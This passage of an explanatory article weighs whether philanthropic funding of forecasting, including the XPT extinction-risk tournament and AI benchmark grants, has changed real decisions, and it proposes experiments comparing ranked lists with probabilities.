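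Another argument is that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions. Instead, it has gone to platforms and tools, while commercial prediction markets let people bet on basketball players and on the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes. The author suspects that forecasting continues to get grants because it is fun, has become part of the movement's culture, and lets people feel that they have improved the world's knowledge when they correct a market from 57% to 53%.

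A lack of paying customers is weaker evidence against forecasts of catastrophes than against forecasts on most other subjects. A better estimate of extinction risk would benefit everybody a little, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. Prediction markets also work badly for questions whose answers are decades away, because traders would have to lock up their money until then. The lack of customers therefore doesn't show that long-run estimates are useless, but it does leave donors without the usual sign that a product works.

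### How much donors have spent

The post puts the movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. This rough total comes from a foundation's grant records and contained at least one error. The post said that the Swift Centre, which provides forecasts to organisations, had received millions of dollars. A member of the centre's staff replied that it had not, and that it earns most of its income from clients. The other figures in the debate cover different things, so they can't be added together.

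| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nearly $100 million | The author's estimate of all the movement's spending on forecasting so far |
| $15.9 million | Grants in 2025 from Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund |
| About $10 million a year | One reader's guess for forecasting related to AI and the long-term future |
| Under $2 million a year | The same reader's guess for forecasting related to animal welfare |

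Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had planned in its *Request for Proposals* to award $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. On 25 February 2026, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. It says the fund became inactive on 30 March but that key forecasting grants continue through its other funds, including the one for AI. The post did not cause the closure, which had already happened when its author welcomed the news. The author still expected the foundation to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting.

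### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, accepted some of the criticism. He said the impact of forecasting had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it, and that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI. But he argued that the research had already influenced important decisions. His institute depends on forecasting grants, an interest he declared.

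Most of his examples are confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards needed as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at US and UK agencies. Outsiders cannot judge how much difference this made.

Rosenberg's best public example is Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform difficult real-world tasks, for which it made $25 million in grants. He said that the XPT partly inspired the call, and the foundation cites the XPT in its explanation. XPT participants had broadly agreed about how fast scores on existing benchmarks would rise but disagreed about how dangerous AI was, so better scores on those tests would do little to settle the argument. The foundation wanted tests hard enough that a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score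 would reassure someone who was worried.

Both groups ranked AI first among the extinction threats, so only their probabilities showed the disagreement. The foundation needed to know that informed people disagreed widely and that their forecasts for existing tests did not explain why, but it did not need to know whether the chance of extinction was 0.38% or 3%.

The example also has weaknesses. The XPT was one of several influences, since the foundation also mentions surprisingly rapid progress in language models and researchers' complaints about existing tests. The two groups agreed only approximately about benchmarks, as their different forecasts for MATH and MMLU show. Finally, the money paid for measuring AI, not directly for reducing the danger.

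### Whether being consulted improves a decision

One reader of Rosenberg's reply objected that saying forecasts informed a policy is not enough, because nobody had shown that the effect was good. Rosenberg agreed. He said the institute shares its confidential cases with its funders, who judge their value, and hopes to publish more of them. That may satisfy the funders, but everyone else has to rely on the judgement of people who have already decided to give money.

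The objection matters because influence can be harmful. The original post's author thought that advising AI companies probably did more harm than good, because it could help them move faster. Open Philanthropy considered a similar argument, that its benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits were greater. Someone who disagrees could accept that the XPT redirected $25 million and count that against the XPT.

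Rosenberg also pointed to citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, RAND reports and newspapers. These show that people notice the numbers, but an official can cite a forecast to defend a choice already made. The founder of a company that has run forecasting projects for more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks wrote that the clients that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, even when the forecasts were good, and that none cancelled because of inaccurate forecasts. The founder thinks managers fail to use good forecasts because acting on them often means admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

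Some of the people involved think the main benefit comes from producing the numbers. An employee of Founders Pledge, another funder, knew of no important institution that would act differently if a forecast were 65% rather than 63%. But making a forecast forces people to choose a clear question, give reasons and find out where they disagree. If so, a careful ranking exercise might provide some of the same benefit. The EPA's officials also had to compare programmes that the agency seldom compared.

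Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, has made a point similar to the post's advice to start with the problem. At a conference at Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he said researchers often start from the academic literature and should instead start with questions policymakers care about. Rosenberg thinks decision-makers often gain most from conditional forecasts, such as estimates of how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

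Rosenberg argues for continued funding because governments and donors are spending many billions on AI policy, so a small fraction is worth spending on better forecasts. If forecasts that cost $100 million affect how people spend $10 billion, they pay for themselves by making that spending more than 1% more effective. This is a modest target, but nobody has measured whether forecasts have met it.

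### Which format has evidence for which effect

| Effect | Ranked lists | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a threat on the agenda | Strong: the EPA's ranking led to years of debate | Fairly strong: government reports and newspapers cite the estimates |
| Changing its share of the money | Weak: the EPA's legal duties limited any shift | Limited: $25 million for AI benchmarks, partly because of the XPT |
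| Making the spending work better | No direct evidence | Some: the EPA applied a similar cost limit to its new cancer rules, but the effect on health is unknown |

The figure that seems to have helped the EPA most was the cost per case avoided, which combines the size of a risk with how much a rule would reduce it and what the rule would cost. Cancer is common enough that scientists can estimate such figures from data. Nobody can estimate them with similar confidence for extinction, so the EPA's experience supports using numbers in general more than it supports using probabilities of disaster like those from the XPT.

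Experiments could provide better evidence. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a social science forecasting platform, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in economics. She already uses forecasts to decide how many participants an experiment needs, and expects this to save money. This use is modest, but researchers could check whether the forecasts helped.

### Separating the format from its publisher

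Even where publication changed something, the publisher may have mattered more than the format. Congress had good reason to notice a ranking by the EPA's own officials, whatever its format. Open Philanthropy had close ties to the Forecasting Research Institute and funded its later project with sceptics and worried experts. The same probabilities from an unknown group might not have led to a call for proposals.

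Researchers could separate the effect of format from the effect of source by giving officials the same threat assessment and varying both. Half would see a ranked list and half would see probabilities. Within each half, some would read that a government department had produced the assessment and others that an unfamiliar institute had. Everyone would then divide a fixed budget among the threats.

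Such an experiment would need about 288 people, 144 for each format, to have an 80% chance of detecting a format effect of 5 percentage points on the share of the budget that officials give to AI. This assumes that the share has a standard deviation of 15 points across officials. Finding that many people is feasible, since Friedman and colleagues recruited 407 national security officials for their experiments. Detecting a 5-point difference between the format's effect under one publisher and its effect under the other would take four times as many people, or about 1,150.

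Real budgets are harder to shift than imaginary ones, in part because of legal constraints like those on the EPA. A stronger test would randomly assign comparable bodies, such as regional emergency planning offices, to receive either a list or probabilities from the same publisher, then track their spending over several years. Researchers could also check whether the spending reduced damage from frequent hazards such as floods, but for extinction they could measure only where the money went.
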